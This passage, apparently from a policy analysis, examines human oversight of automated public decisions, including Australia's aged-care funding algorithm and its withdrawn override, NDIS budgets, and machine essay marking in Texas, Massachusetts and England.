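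Laboratory results could make reviewers in an office like that look better or worse than they are. Participants in experiments have no backlog, no supervisor and no months of seeing the system give correct answers, all of which probably increase deference. They also have no training in benefit law, no professional duty and no claimant on the phone, which probably makes them worse at spotting errors than a caseworker would be. Green and Chen accept that their participants were not experts, but give reasons to expect experts to behave somewhat similarly. Judges show many of the same biases as other people. In a simulated sentencing exercise with 340 judges, a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. The safest finding to carry over seems to be that a displayed score changes decisions, though how much and in which direction depends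 on the office.

### Changing what the reviewer sees and does

If anchoring is part of the problem, reviewers could judge a case before they see the software's output. Jonas would open Marta's file, enter her regular monthly income himself, and only then see the software's figure. If the two differed, he would go back to the documents. Reviewers have to judge the specific case. Gaudeul and colleagues had participants state which kinds of applicant they preferred before they saw any AI grades, and the grades still shifted their choices.

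Warnings and explanations have worked less well. The professionals in that experiment knew that relying on the discriminatory model might lead them to discriminate, and their screens showed how each characteristic had affected the grade, yet they followed that model as much as the fair one. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations about race. This modest gain may fade within two weeks in a real job.

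Requiring reasons for agreement as well as for overrides would remove the uneven burden in the Home Office's procedure. If Jonas had to write a two-minute note whichever way he decided, an override would take him no more work than a confirmation. A good note would say which document supports the result, for example "payslips for March to May match the tax record", because a reviewer can't truthfully write that without opening the documents. But hurried staff would paste the same sentence into every file, so a supervisor would have to read some of the notes.

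The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions turned out well. An agency could meet both needs cheaply by telling reviewers which kinds of case the software gets wrong and which refusals claimants later had overturned. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating staff to protect their attention and setting aside work that preserves their skills. In a benefits office, that work could be a few claims each week that officials decide without the software.

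Most of these changes take time. With three minutes of reading and a two-minute note, Jonas can finish 90 cases a day instead of 100. If he also has to work out each claimant's income before seeing the software's answer, he will need closer to the original ten minutes per case and can finish 45 a day. An agency whose budget already assumes two-minute reviews would have to ask for its funding to be restored.

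## Taking away the power to override

Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who isn't allowed to change the result. In Australian aged care, an assessor can spend up to three hours on one older person with complex needs, but since 1 November 2025 assessors have not been allowed to change the level of ongoing home support that the software assigns. The government didn't remove this power to save money on assessors. In December 2024 it awarded A$1.5bn in five-year contracts for assessments, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

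### From an assessor's answers to a level of support

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme for older people who need regular help to stay at home. An assessor visits or telephones the person, asks how they manage, and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The form includes 11 established clinical tests of things like memory and mobility, and the assessor uses the ones that fit the case. An algorithm then puts the person in one of eight levels, each with a bigger budget than the last. It can instead place them in a separate programme of more basic help, or find them ineligible. A second algorithm decides how urgent the case is. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve care, then makes the formal decision.

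The algorithm that sets the level works in three layers, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. It starts with what the person can do, such as walking or washing. It then accounts for how well their existing help meets their needs. Last, it adjusts for "compounding factors", meaning complications that make one person harder to support than another with similar abilities.

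The tool falls somewhere between hand-written rules and a learned model. The department says it is rule-based and not artificial intelligence (HelloCare, 2025), which is fair in that the same answers always produce the same level. But the department built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, and an official's email of October 2025 describes its third layer as a set of regression equations, which estimate statistically how much each factor should count.

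Suppose Joan, an 84-year-old client, can wash and dress herself on a good day. Her daughter cooks, shops and stays overnight, but is about to go into hospital for a long stay. The assessor types this into a free-text box, which the algorithm doesn't use. The algorithm treats most of Joan's needs as met and puts her in level 3, but the assessor thinks she will need level 5 within a month. The assessor can correct a wrong answer on the form but can't change the level.

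At a Senate hearing in 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, an official from the department, replied that they provide "a point of check and balance", according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The delegates check that the assessor has filled in the form properly. Atkinson said the free text helps the assessor write the person's support plan, which sets out how to use the money. So people check the answers that go into the algorithm and have real influence over the plan, but their review of the level is nominal, even though they have the time and information that Jonas lacked.

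### How the override disappeared

The tool's early versions allowed overrides. Development began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. Atkinson told the senators that assessors could override the result during that trial. From April 2023 the department ran a three-month national trial with real clients, which produced 22,002 assessments.

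The department then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system. The consultants did not examine the model itself. Their opinion mainly covered a system that would run alongside funding assessments without setting the funding, and they advised that any such system should run for a period without affecting anyone's money. They wrote that it was "out of scope" to examine whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to decide how much final responsibility a person should keep.

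Their review also found that some data were sparse. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial, or at most about 660, completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression. The consultants thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. An algorithm built on these data has relatively few examples of people whose care is likely to be complicated.

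The Medical Republic reports that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, the senior official at the hearing, said that the choice to use an algorithm went through "normal budget deliberate processes" and that the decision to remove the override was "made by government". He couldn't say when officials had first briefed ministers on using an algorithm. Although the override was removed during a budget round, this wasn't necessarily done to save money. The Medical Republic's account of the hearing doesn't link the decision to any saving, but it does include the department's complaint that human assessors had given some people more than they needed.

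HelloCare reports that about a year later, in May 2025, the department's workforce guide still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, and that the software had buttons for doing so. In mid-October 2025, two weeks before the launch, officials were still settling the wording of their internal notes on overrides.

Assessors got the new instructions on 31 October, the day before the programme began. In a notice issued with the updated manual, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing said assessors could override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home. They "should not use the override function" to move someone between levels of ongoing support, such as from level 3 to level 4. The department called this a clarification, but it withdrew a power that the May guide had given assessors.

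Officials also prepared answers for the assessment organisations they telephoned that day. They expected to be asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the right outcome once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. Their suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used clinical judgement when completing the form, and that the department would monitor the results. None of this is evidence that the levels match what people need. Another prepared answer was that overrides would not be allowed for First Nations people, but that assessors were encouraged to use culturally appropriate tests.

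The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases. The department planned to monitor how often they used it and, as part of contract management, to raise any use outside the guidance with the organisations that employ them. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. An assessor who pressed the button for Joan would therefore create a problem for their employer.

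There is some dispute about whether the law required this. The department argues that the criteria for each level, set out in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, leave no room for a level other than the one the tool produces. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section never mentions overriding, and that the ban appears in a user guide. Scarr sits on the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules and said nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines like these would follow.

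The department probably has the better legal argument. The Aged Care Act requires delegates to follow the criteria in the rules, so the rules can exclude overrides without expressly forbidding them. But Scarr's complaint about scrutiny still holds, because a senator could read the whole section without learning that an assessor's judgement of the right level would no longer count. A reader couldn't work out a level from the section either, since the October email confirms that the rules leave out the third layer's equations.

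### The argument for consistency

The department's main reason for removing discretion is fairness. Pugh told the Senate hearing that under the previous programme, Home Care Packages, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20–25% of packages at the highest of the programme's four levels overall, but as many as 60% in some parts of the country. Recipients had also built up A$4bn in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

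The Australian National Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Because money is limited, if an assessor in one region routinely gives clients the top level, less remains for people elsewhere whose assessors are stricter. Someone with an articulate son or daughter may also get more from a sympathetic assessor than someone who attends alone. An algorithm that uses only the answers removes that advantage at the last step.

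The figures only partly support the argument. A region where 60% of approvals are at the top level may have generous assessors, or it may have older and sicker residents or fewer care homes. To measure the effect of discretion, the department would have to give the same case to several assessors and compare their answers. The unspent money is ambiguous too, because people also underspend when no local provider has staff to send.

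The algorithm also makes only the last step consistent. Two assessors can still score the same person's walking differently, particularly if one visits and the other phones, as happens in about 24% of assessments. An assessor who thinks Joan needs level 5 may also be tempted to choose the more severe answer when in doubt, which is the kind of discretion Lipsky thought rules couldn't remove. If assessors do this, the department's monitoring will find fewer disagreements with the algorithm, and its data on older people's needs will become less accurate.

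Still, a consistent system can beat a discretionary one even if it has known faults. Imagine 1,000 people who should all get level 5:

| Who decides | Correct | Wrong | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors alone | 600 | 200 get level 4, 200 get level 6 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm alone | 850 | 150 get level 3 | 4.70 |
| Algorithm, careful overrides | 900 | 50 get level 3, 50 get level 6 | 4.95 |
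| Algorithm, loose overrides | 800 | 50 get level 3, 150 get level 6 | 5.05 |

In this invented example, assessors working alone make 400 mistakes, spread more or less at random. The algorithm makes only 150, but suppose they all affect people with a fast-moving illness that the form handles badly. Each of them loses two levels, and asking for another assessor won't help. If overrides are allowed, assessors correct 100 of those 150 mistakes. If they are careful, they also wrongly raise 50 people who already had the right level, and the total falls to 100 mistakes. If they are too generous and raise 150 such people, the total rises to 200, more than the algorithm makes alone.

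So whether to allow overrides depends on how well assessors can tell a wrong level from a right one. The department could have measured this by letting assessors record the level they would have chosen, without applying it, and having experts examine a sample of the cases where they disagreed with the algorithm. But both kinds of override in the table cost more than the algorithm alone, and in the department's budget, as in that of Marta's agency, justified and needless increases both appear as spending.

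### What the critics argue

Critics say the algorithm makes errors of its own, which tend to underestimate people's needs. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that it may set funding systematically lower than experts would, underestimating problems with memory, safety and complex care. It adds that no studies have established how well these combined assessments predict the services people go on to use. That seems the most serious gap in the department's case, because there is no independent standard for judging whether a level is right.

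Open Forum also argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. The errors partly cancel if one test overstates a person's needs and another understates them, but they build up when they have a common cause, for example when a proud client plays down every difficulty to a stranger on the phone. An assessor who visits may notice the unopened post and the empty fridge, but these observations affect the level only if they fit one of the scored questions.

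The clearest example is people with motor neurone disease. The disease can take away someone's ability to walk, speak and swallow within months, but an assessment records their condition on a single day. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to identify how urgent these cases were, and that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. The pathway is a sensible fix, but it covers only one illness.

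Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* cites the industry body Ageing Australia, which says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't give an error rate, since nobody collects examples of people who got the right level of support. Care providers also earn more when clients have bigger budgets, which is a reason to have the examples checked independently but not to dismiss them.

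### What the review requests can and can't show

An older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 requests for review in the first seven months or so after the tool became mandatory, to early June 2026, against 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old arrangements. Requests were therefore arriving about ten times as fast.

Part of the rise may come from assessors losing the power to override. An assessor who once would have settled a disagreement by changing the level can now only suggest that the client ask for a review. Press coverage will also have encouraged people to complain.

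At the Senate hearing, when the department had registered about 800 requests, it had finalised 181, and 24 of those had led to a different decision. By early June it had finalised 606. Liao's figures account for 541 of them:

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not listed | 65 |
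| Still open | 383 |

The department changed 22% of the decisions behind the finalised requests, or 59% counting only the cases that reviewers either affirmed or changed. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are not a random sample. They believe their level is too low, and they or a relative have the energy to write to the department within four weeks. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than 1 in 100 people asked for a review. Many of the others were probably satisfied, but some will have been too ill to object.

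These figures have another weakness as a test of the algorithm. If section 81-10 binds the delegate to the tool's result, it presumably binds the reviewer too. A reviewer could then correct an assessor's wrong answer and run the tool again, but could not decide that the tool had reached the wrong level from correct answers. The 132 changes would then mostly reflect mistakes by people. Review would not correct the algorithm's own errors, such as its failure to account for Joan's daughter going into hospital, so the review statistics would make the software look better than it is.

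### The Senate, the minister and the Ombudsman

The government resisted restoring the override for months. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said in March 2026 that the tool was "doing a good job". In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation, which Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In June, The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the government's "rapid review" of how the tool sets priorities would not consider human oversight.

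The opposition's health spokesperson, Anne Ruston, then introduced a bill to bring the override back. It would let qualified assessors raise the tool's result when they believe it has underestimated someone's needs or urgency. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could be reassessed if they thought the algorithm had got it wrong. The change would almost certainly cost money because assessors could only raise a result, like the New Zealand officials who may override only in a claimant's favour.

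The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 with the support of the opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock (Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). Labor, which governs, voted against it and holds a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill can't become law unless the government supports it. On the day of the vote, Rae promised a new form of human oversight, to be worked out over the winter (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee that oversight.

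The government has also introduced an escalation pathway for complex cases where the level doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change the information that goes into the tool, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called this "a sensible approach" and asked for independent advocates to take part and for clearer rights of appeal.

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 was harsher. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, and recommended changing the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.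 The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to the escalation process.

The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt. One was to give people plain explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman said that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

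Opening the algorithm to outside scrutiny would not have been technically difficult. In the email of 19 October 2025, the official wrote that outside experts could examine it "as it is not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year later and 20 days before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but couldn't yet tell whether experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

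The report is strong evidence of how the department ran the system but weaker evidence of how well it works, because the investigators did not test whether its results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The department defended the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Liao reported that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch while officials kept citing a large trial. Assessors had tried out the questions, and the department had used their answers to build the algorithm, but nobody had followed the consultants' advice to run the final version on clients while a person still set the funding.

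The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and that review should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027. In early December 2026, Joan's assessor still had to accept level 3. How much the January route will help depends on whether the person handling her case can change the level or only rerun the algorithm.

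### Computer-generated budgets for disabled people

Australia plans to use a similar method in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Now, an official reads a person's reports and decides which supports are reasonable and necessary. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards software that generates a budget after someone has assessed the person's needs, and widespread worry that this amounts to "robo-planning".

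The Guardian reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to amend the budget the program produces. It also reported that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, would lose its power to change a plan itself but could send the person back for another assessment.

This change would matter to someone like Sam, an invented man who needs two carers to lift him safely but has funding for one. Today the tribunal can order the money for a second carer. Under the new arrangement it could only order a new assessment. If the new assessor gave the same answers, the program would produce the same budget, and Sam would win his appeal but still not get the second carer.

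The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, denies that the assessment is automated, and it is correct that a person will carry it out. But people also carry out aged care assessments, in person or by phone, and the dispute there is about the next step, when software calculates funding from the answers. If no official can change that amount, the budget decision is automated in every way that matters to Sam, however thorough the interview was.

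The aged care tool has at least been used in completed assessments, but ministers are counting on savings in disability support before the new budgets are in use. The May 2026 federal budget forecast A$37.8bn in savings from the scheme over four years. In mid-August, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that a bill largely keeping those cuts was likely to pass the Senate that week with the Coalition's support. Critics doubted that the state services meant to replace some of the support would be ready in time. That figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much ministers expect to save through computer-generated budgets. But if those budgets are too low for people like Sam, the government will have to find new money to raise them.

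## Showing people only the cases the machine is unsure of: exam marking and content moderation

In Australian aged care, a person assesses every client but cannot change the level of support that the software assigns. Exam authorities and online platforms often let reviewers replace the software's answer with their own, but show them only the cases that the software selects, usually with a confidence threshold. The exam and moderation systems described here are mostly learned models, with some fixed rules around them.

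### How routing by confidence works

Suppose a state wants software to mark essays. Before the exam, people mark a few thousand sample essays, and a model learns which features go with which marks. The developers keep some of those essays out of the training and check how often the model's mark matches the human one. They use the results to build a second model, which gives each new essay a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the first model's mark is to match a person's.

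When the real essays arrive, the software gives each one a mark and a confidence score. Essays with confidence scores below the threshold go to human readers, whose marks replace the software's. For the rest, the software's mark is final unless someone challenges it.

As an invented example, take 1,000,000 essays at $3 for each human reading.

| Share sent to people | Cost of reading | Marked only by machine | Machine-only marks that are wrong |
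|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $750,000 | 750,000 | 2%, or 15,000 |
| 10% | $300,000 | 900,000 | 2.5%, or 22,500 |

When the office lowers the threshold, people no longer read 150,000 essays, and the machine gives 7,500 of them (5%) the wrong mark. The office saves $450,000, or $60 for each extra student with a wrong mark.

Routing by confidence is still a good way to spend a limited budget. Suppose the machine is wrong on 20% of the 100,000 essays it is least sure of, and that readers correct every error they see. Spending the first $300,000 then corrects 20,000 errors at $15 each, and spending the next $450,000 corrects 7,500 at $60 each. Reading a random quarter of the essays would also cost $750,000 but correct about 10,600 errors instead of 27,500.

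The confidence threshold below which essays go to a human reader can also be used to control spending. An official with $300,000, enough for 100,000 readings, can set the threshold so that 100,000 essays fall below it, however accurate the machine is. Lowering the threshold to cut spending needs no new law, and students and teachers can't see the change. If the readers are temporary staff, the office can hire fewer of them the next year without dismissing anyone.

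The office won't see the problem in its override rate either. The rate fell when Marta's agency cut the time for each review, but here it rises from 11% of the essays people read to 20%, because the remaining readers get only the hardest cases. A manager could fairly say that each reading now achieves more, even though the number of uncorrected wrong marks has risen by half.

If reviewers see only the cases the machine is unsure of, they can't catch its errors in cases it is sure of, like Marta's. Exam readers who see only low-confidence essays can learn a lot about what makes the machine unsure, but nothing about where it is sure and wrong. An office can find those errors only if reviewers also read a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

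### What Texas sends to people

Texas tests its school students with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). A redesign in 2023 gave the test six to seven times as many written answers. In December 2023 the state education agency began marking most of them with what it calls an automated scoring engine, and it used the engine for the main spring tests from 2024. An agency spokesman told The Gatesville Messenger that this let the state score answers "faster and at a lower cost".

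The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, and expected to save $15m to $20m a year. That saving is an estimate of the extra cost if people had marked every answer on the redesigned test. In 2026 the agency told The Austin Chronicle that it had cut almost 10,000 of about 15,000 scorers, for a net saving of about $9.8m. The figures differ, but both accounts describe a cut of roughly two-thirds in the number of scorers. Without the engine, the state might have gone back to more multiple-choice questions, and the agency's director of student assessment said it wanted to keep as many written answers as it could.

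The engine is a learned model, trained to mark on about 3,000 human-scored answers. It doesn't generate text or change from one answer to the next, and the agency denies that it is artificial intelligence like ChatGPT.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers the reading and language arts tests, gives the fullest account of how answers are routed to people. Fixed rules give some answers zero, and no person sees those. The engine marks the rest. A random sample of about 10% then goes to people, along with answers that look unusual and answers on which the engine's confidence is low. People marked 28.2% of the 9.69 million answers that spring.

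| Why a person marked the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 0.93m | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or score | 0.22m | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1.59m | 16.4% |
| Total | 2.74m | 28.2% |

The agency ranks the answers to each question by the engine's confidence and sends those below the 10th percentile to people, rather than sending answers that have a particular chance of being wrong. So about one answer in ten goes to a person whether the engine is marking well or badly that year. The share was higher in 2024 only because the agency retrained the engine during the exam period, and people marked the answers that either version was least sure of.

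The Texas Education Agency then considered dropping the older version from the routing, which would have sent fewer answers to people. To keep the share sent to people at 25%, it suggested raising the confidence threshold or enlarging the random sample. The agency therefore chooses the share first and sets the threshold to meet it. This gives students some protection, because the agency describes 25% as a minimum and an official can't quietly reduce it to 10%. But nothing in the method would raise the share if the engine became less reliable.

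Texas's readers work under better conditions than Jonas in one respect. They mark each answer without seeing the engine's mark, so it can't anchor their judgement, and their mark counts instead of the engine's. Two readers mark every essay sent to a human, and an expert settles any large difference between their marks.

### How well the engine marks

On short answers in the random sample, the engine gave the same mark as people 87% of the time on average, and two people marking the same answer agreed 85% of the time. On the low-confidence answers, the engine agreed with people 73% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79% of the time. The confidence score therefore finds answers that the engine marks less well, and many of them are hard for people too.

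If the random sample is representative, a person would agree with the engine on roughly 90% of the short answers it was confident enough to mark alone. The other 10% aren't all errors, since two competent readers often differ by a point. Still, several hundred thousand students probably received a higher or lower mark than a person would have given them.

Essays are harder to judge. Readers award up to six points for ideas and four for conventions such as grammar. In the random sample, the engine's mark on each scale was within a point of the human mark for about 87% to 93% of essays, depending on the grade. Among low-confidence essays, the share with a larger gap reached 30% in one grade.

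An essay automatically receives zero, without human marking, if it has fewer than nine words, if at least 80% of it matches the passage or the question, if it is mostly in Spanish on an English test, or if it is a refusal such as "I don't know". These rules decided the scores of about 10% of the 3.2 million essays, and nearly 16% in third grade, where most pupils are eight or nine. Many of those essays surely deserved zero, and human readers also have codes for answers that are too short or copied. But the rules produce no confidence score, and the random check leaves these essays out, so the agency's good results for the engine don't show whether those zeros were correct.

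### The rise in zeros

School leaders were the first to notice the zeros on written answers. After the December 2023 tests, the superintendent in Lewisville, near Dallas, described a "drastic increase" in them and couldn't tell whether the question or the new scoring was to blame. The Dallas superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students, depending on grade, were scoring zero. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Can Confidence in the STAAR Test Get Any Lower?* (2024), a speaker named Finan told Austin's school trustees that 846,231 students, about one in six, had scored zero on their essays, and that a machine, not a person, had given those scores.

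The last claim goes too far, because people marked more than a quarter of the answers in spring 2024 and gave some of the zeros. For example, when the engine sent them answers full of words it didn't recognise, they gave zero to at least 97%.

The agency gave two other explanations. Before the redesign, only blank answers scored zero, but the new marking scheme also gives zero to answers with no coherent structure or evidence. And most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score.

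The random sample supports the agency on the narrower question of whether the engine marks harshly. In seven of the eight grades, the engine's average mark for ideas was slightly higher than the human average for the same essays. For conventions, it was higher in four grades and lower in four. If the engine had wrongly given zeros on a large scale, its averages would have been well below the human ones. This evidence doesn't cover the automatic zeros or the December 2023 tests that started the argument.

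Texas also grades schools from A to F based partly on these tests. If a school fails five years in a row, the state education commissioner must close it or replace the district's elected board.

### What re-marking found

Schools and parents can ask for a person to re-mark a test for $50, which the state waives if the score goes up. In 2024 Dallas sent in more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% gained points. In 2025 it sent 5,420 tests, and 35% gained points, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). By then, schools and families across Texas had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, and 28% of those submitted had changed scores.

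Like the aged care review requests, these figures don't give an error rate, because schools choose which tests to send. A re-mark also can't lower a score. Suppose the engine marks exactly as well as a person, and a second reader disagrees with it on 40 of every 100 essays, scoring half of them higher and half lower. Re-marking would raise 20 scores, and the 20 that the second reader marked lower would stay the same. One test in five would improve, even though the engine was no worse than a human marker.

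Chief Justice Scott Brister of a Texas appeals court made a similar point in July 2025, when the court ruled against school districts that had challenged the scoring. He wrote that re-marking can show that a machine and a person disagree, but not necessarily which is right. The court relied on experts for the state, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who sits on a committee that advises Texas on its tests. Ho testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement and not to the scoring system.

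The third-grade results are harder to explain by ordinary disagreement between markers. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests in 2025; 85% gained points, and nearly 40% gained four or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of submitted third-grade tests gained points. If markers were equally likely to disagree upwards and downwards, we would expect no more than half to rise. Schools' careful choice of which tests to submit accounts for part of the difference, but gains of four points are much larger than ordinary disagreement. Gains that large could come from young children's short essays that wrongly received an automatic zero, though the published numbers don't show how many of these tests began at zero.

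Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas submitted 59 tests for re-marking, and 22 gained points. Seven of those students moved from failing to passing, and some avoided a remedial class. The principal thought that few parents at the school, where most families have low incomes, would have risked $50 to have a test re-marked. The Austin Chronicle reports that re-marking raised the scores of 38 schools in Arlington in December 2025, and moved some of them from an F to a D.

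A wider check can find errors that nobody has challenged. In a separate annual review, state experts rechecked very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, which the scoring engine doesn't mark. The Texas Tribune reports that scores rose on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. That is roughly 27,000 exams, over four times as many as were corrected at the request of schools and families. These errors show that Texas's marking problems are not confined to the learned model.

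### Sending people the cases that matter most

In September 2025 Texas passed House Bill 8, which will replace the STAAR tests from the 2027–28 school year and requires people to re-mark certain reading tests without anyone having to request it. The Texas Education Agency started early, with the December 2025 high school tests. From then on, people re-mark a student's essay whenever the student is one point short of the next level, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

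This rule selects essays by how much a mistake would matter to the student rather than by how sure the engine is. Suppose the engine confidently marks two students' essays a point too low. The first student is in the middle of a band, so the extra point would change nothing. The second is one point short of passing. Under the old routing, a person would have read the second essay only if it fell into the random sample or someone paid for a re-mark. Now a person reads it without anyone having to ask. The rule doesn't help a student two points short, and it ignores students whose mark is too high, but for a student one point short, review no longer depends on a family having $50 or a principal willing to risk the school's money.

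Benefits agencies could copy this idea. Marta's agency could send an official every refusal that would stop a household's only income, whatever the matching software's confidence score. Under that rule, Marta's file would have gone to Jonas, and the agency could have worked out the cost in advance.

Other American states are adopting machine marking on similar terms. According to a newsletter from the education company ClassCloud, New Jersey has a two-year, $58.7m contract for new adaptive tests with Cambium Assessment, which supplies Texas's marking engine, and machines will mark about 75% of the essays.

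### Massachusetts: errors too thinly spread to notice

A fault in the AI marking of Massachusetts's state tests (MCAS) gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 2025. The state called it a temporary technical issue. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the fault affected 145 districts, with an average of one or two students' scores in each.

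The state sends districts preliminary results each summer and gives them time to report discrepancies. In mid-July, a third-grade teacher in Lowell noticed marks that didn't fit the pupils' writing. Two essays were off by a point or two, and a third had received zero out of seven when it deserved six. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated, re-marked the affected essays and checked further batches at random. It had resolved the problem by early August, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

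People doing routine checks would have struggled to find this fault. jimkang, in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, objects that people look at only 10% of students' work. If that figure is right and the 10% is a random sample, people read about 75,000 essays, roughly 140 of them with a faulty mark. Those 140 would lower the rate of agreement between machine and human marks by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to stand out among thousands of ordinary disagreements. An alert for very large differences, such as a zero where a reader gives six, would work better, because human markers rarely differ by that much.

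Unlike any reader hired by the state, the teacher knew how her pupils wrote, and she saw the preliminary results before the marks became final. The same pause in other services would let a caseworker or family member who knows the person look at a decision before it takes effect. This only works if somebody looks, and the 1,400 marks might have stood if one teacher in Lowell had been on holiday in July.

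### England: no machine as the only marker

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow the Texas arrangement. In September 2023 it wrote to all exam boards to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons in its policy paper on AI: the rules require human judgement in marking, and possible bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency could make results unfair. The paper doesn't count computer marking as AI if it follows a scheme set entirely by people and can't adapt.

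The position hasn't changed since. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over marking in high-stakes exams, but promising for training markers and checking their work. Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 to put more emphasis on innovation and growth, but its announcement says "our regulatory approach remains the same". BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reproduces the announcement in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

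The rule against AI being the sole marker leaves open how much human marking is enough. An exam board that sent 25% of answers to people could argue that AI was not the sole marker of the exam, although it would be the sole marker of the other 75%. *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper (Williamson, 2026), refers in one passage to AI as a "sole or primary marker", which would rule this out, but also describes how much human involvement is enough as a key question for regulators. It considers having people second-mark every answer or only some, or having experts monitor the overall statistics. Having people read every answer would remove much of the saving that makes AI attractive.

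Williamson also doubts that confidence scores from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are reliable enough to decide which essays a person should read, because the models' stated confidence doesn't necessarily match how often they are right. Williamson cites research in which newer scoring engines gave essays with shuffled words or fluent nonsense higher marks than they deserved. Such an essay may never reach a human reader, because the engine can score it with high confidence. Texas has partly dealt with this by flagging unusual answers separately from low-confidence ones.

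English exam boards write new questions each year and seldom try them out on students first, so they can't know in advance how well a model will mark the answers. Researchers cited by Williamson recommend checking the model against human marks on each new set of questions, but admit that this removes much of the benefit of automated marking. Texas does something similar when it retrains its engine on human-marked answers from the current exam.

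Ofqual prefers the reverse order, in which a person marks every script and software looks for marks that seem out of line. A software error then leads, at worst, to a second reading. But the exam board still has to pay all its markers, and results can't come much faster.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues for going further. The association represents the digital assessment industry, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right in its main argument that human markers get tired and their standards drift over a long marking season. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and passed the responses it marked with lower confidence to people. As with Texas, the figure needs comparing with how often two trained examiners agree on the same answers.

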